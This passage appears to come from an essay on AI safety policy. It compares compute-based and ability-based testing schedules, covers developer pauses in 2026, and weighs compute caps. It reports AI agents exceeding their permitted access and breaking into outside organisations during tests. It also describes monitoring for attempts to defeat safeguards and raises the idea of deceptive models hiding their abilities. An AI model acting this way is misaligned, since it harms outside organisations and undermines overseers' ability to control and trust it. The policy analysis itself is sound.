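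The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer uses compute to set the interval between tests. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

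Testing at fixed intervals becomes less safe as progress speeds up. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold. In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the slower rate and ninefold at the faster one. If danger begins at 8D, a six-monthly test would leave a safety factor of at least 2.7 at the slower rate, but might come too late at the faster one. Anthropic also tests models as it releases them, so it doesn't rely on the reports alone.

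Anthropic's commitments to delay are conditional. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained. It may end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections that Anthropic can't yet match. In April it clarified that it is free to pause in other circumstances.

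A weak AGI wouldn't trigger either commitment. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress and further acceleration seems likely. The slow learner couldn't replace one of them, and the weak stage would be long over by the time a developer had a model that could.

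OpenAI has also moved towards specific abilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the high level in any of them needs strong enough safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical level also needs them during development. The framework is better suited to preventing known kinds of harm than to finding general intelligence, because a system could be generally intelligent and still be poor at all three.

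### Resources that a compute trigger misses

When OpenAI announced that revision, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". Its tests therefore had to become faster and easier to repeat. A rule that applies only after a large training run would miss such improvements.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, because OpenAI was getting more improvement from further training of a smaller model. A rule that required a new test only when raw training compute rose would not have required one for GPT-5, although it was clearly the better model.

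Effective compute avoids part of this problem because it counts better methods as well as more computation. But Anthropic planned to measure it during the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic had no comparable measure for fine-tuning and other later improvements, so it went by elapsed time and allowed six months' worth of these improvements to build up before a full assessment.

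A developer can also add resources after training has ended. It can give a model more time to think, run more copies of it, connect it to other software, or let it remember earlier work. Suppose the developer of the slow learner adds a lasting memory for every customer. The slow learner now keeps what it learns from one conversation to the next, and may start to improve at everything. Because training compute hasn't changed, a test triggered by increases in training compute wouldn't take place, and a test held every six months might come six months late.

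Permissions deserve the same care, because a system that can only suggest changes to a company's software does much less damage when it is wrong than one that can make them itself. The commenter's original proposal covered privileges as well as compute, but it isn't obvious what doubling privileges would mean. A developer could instead list privileges in order of risk, for example reading files, changing files, using the internet and spending money, and require a new test before granting each one.

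Evaluators could give an existing model eight times its usual thinking time, or a much longer memory, in a closed test and see what it can do before any customer gets these resources. In this respect they are easier to control than training, because the only way to find out what a model with eight times the training compute can do is to build it, and it might be dangerous. Tests with extra resources cost more, and a closed environment can't perfectly imitate the outside world, but the tests would give some of the warning that slow scaling is supposed to provide.

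### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to complete tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

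OpenAI gave two main reasons. Its agents had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. Rapid progress in its internal research had made the matter more urgent.

OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. This resembles the commenter's proposal, since OpenAI wanted more evidence from small steps before taking a large one. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

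OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored. Automated systems check for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the most serious alerts are false alarms, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. These intervals are much shorter than any Anthropic or OpenAI had set for tests of ability, but the system checks only for bad behaviour, so a weak AGI that behaved well would raise no alert.

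Anthropic took similar steps after its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents in which its agents exceeded their permitted access, this time halting training, testing and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

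The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop when it has a strong enough reason, even with competitors close behind, but much weaker evidence that slow scaling would catch a weak AGI. The companies paused because of incidents and one specific ability, in systems that were already very capable. A model that could learn anything, but learned badly, would have given neither company a reason to stop. Two weeks is also probably too short to find out whether a model can learn many unfamiliar games over hundreds of attempts, though it is long enough to secure a computer network.

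### Caps instead of tests

A limit on computing power could help when no step size is small enough, because a system becomes dangerous before anyone can detect its generality. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes legal caps of 10²⁷ operations for training an AI system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. A system running at the second cap would take about 116 days to perform as many operations as the training cap allows.

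A cap doesn't depend on a test, so a deceptive system can't evade it by hiding its abilities. The limit on running a system is also relevant to the dispute between Ruthenis and his commenter, because it restricts how fast a mildly superhuman system could think and how many copies could work together.

But somebody has to choose the limit without knowing where the danger begins. A limit that is too high takes effect too late, and one that is too low blocks safe, useful systems. A fixed limit also allows more capable models as algorithms improve. With the threefold yearly improvement in Anthropic's example, a model trained at the limit two years from now would perform like one trained today with nine times as much compute. The authorities would have to lower the limit regularly to keep the same margin. A limit on operations also doesn't restrict memory or permissions, which may be what a particular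 weak AGI lacks.

A government or a group of developers could cap training compute until evaluators had thoroughly tested the existing models, then double the cap. This would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, because competitors would have to wait too. The cap would be hard to enforce, since every developer would have an incentive to understate how much compute it had used.

### Tracking abilities instead of AGI

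If nobody can say when a system becomes general, perhaps policy shouldn't depend on it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take this view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where they argue for tracking specific abilities because "AGI" is too vague a term. (Later that year Hendrycks led the attempt to make it precise with ten scored abilities.)

This is the best practical answer to much of the problem. A government doesn't need to settle whether a model is general before acting on evidence that it can help someone make a biological weapon. With Astra, a cybersecurity result was enough for OpenAI to impose stricter controls while people were still arguing about what counts as AGI. Missing a weak AGI also does less harm if the developer notices each dangerous ability as it appears.

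Raising resources slowly works as a check only if abilities appear one at a time, with enough warning. They probably do in a drilled system, because its developer has to train it on each kind of task. A general system that had just gained enough memory or compute might improve at many things together, including some that nobody had put on the list. Its scores in biology and cybersecurity could both go from low at one test to dangerously high at the next. Each increase in resources would then have to be small enough to give warning of even the most sudden combination of abilities.

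A developer can reduce this weakness by also tracking a model's ability to learn. If a new model needed only half as many attempts as its predecessor to master many unrelated invented games, the developer could switch from quadrupling resources at each step to doubling them, and hold back new permissions. It could do this without deciding whether the model was an AGI, and even if the model still scored low on every test of dangerous abilities.
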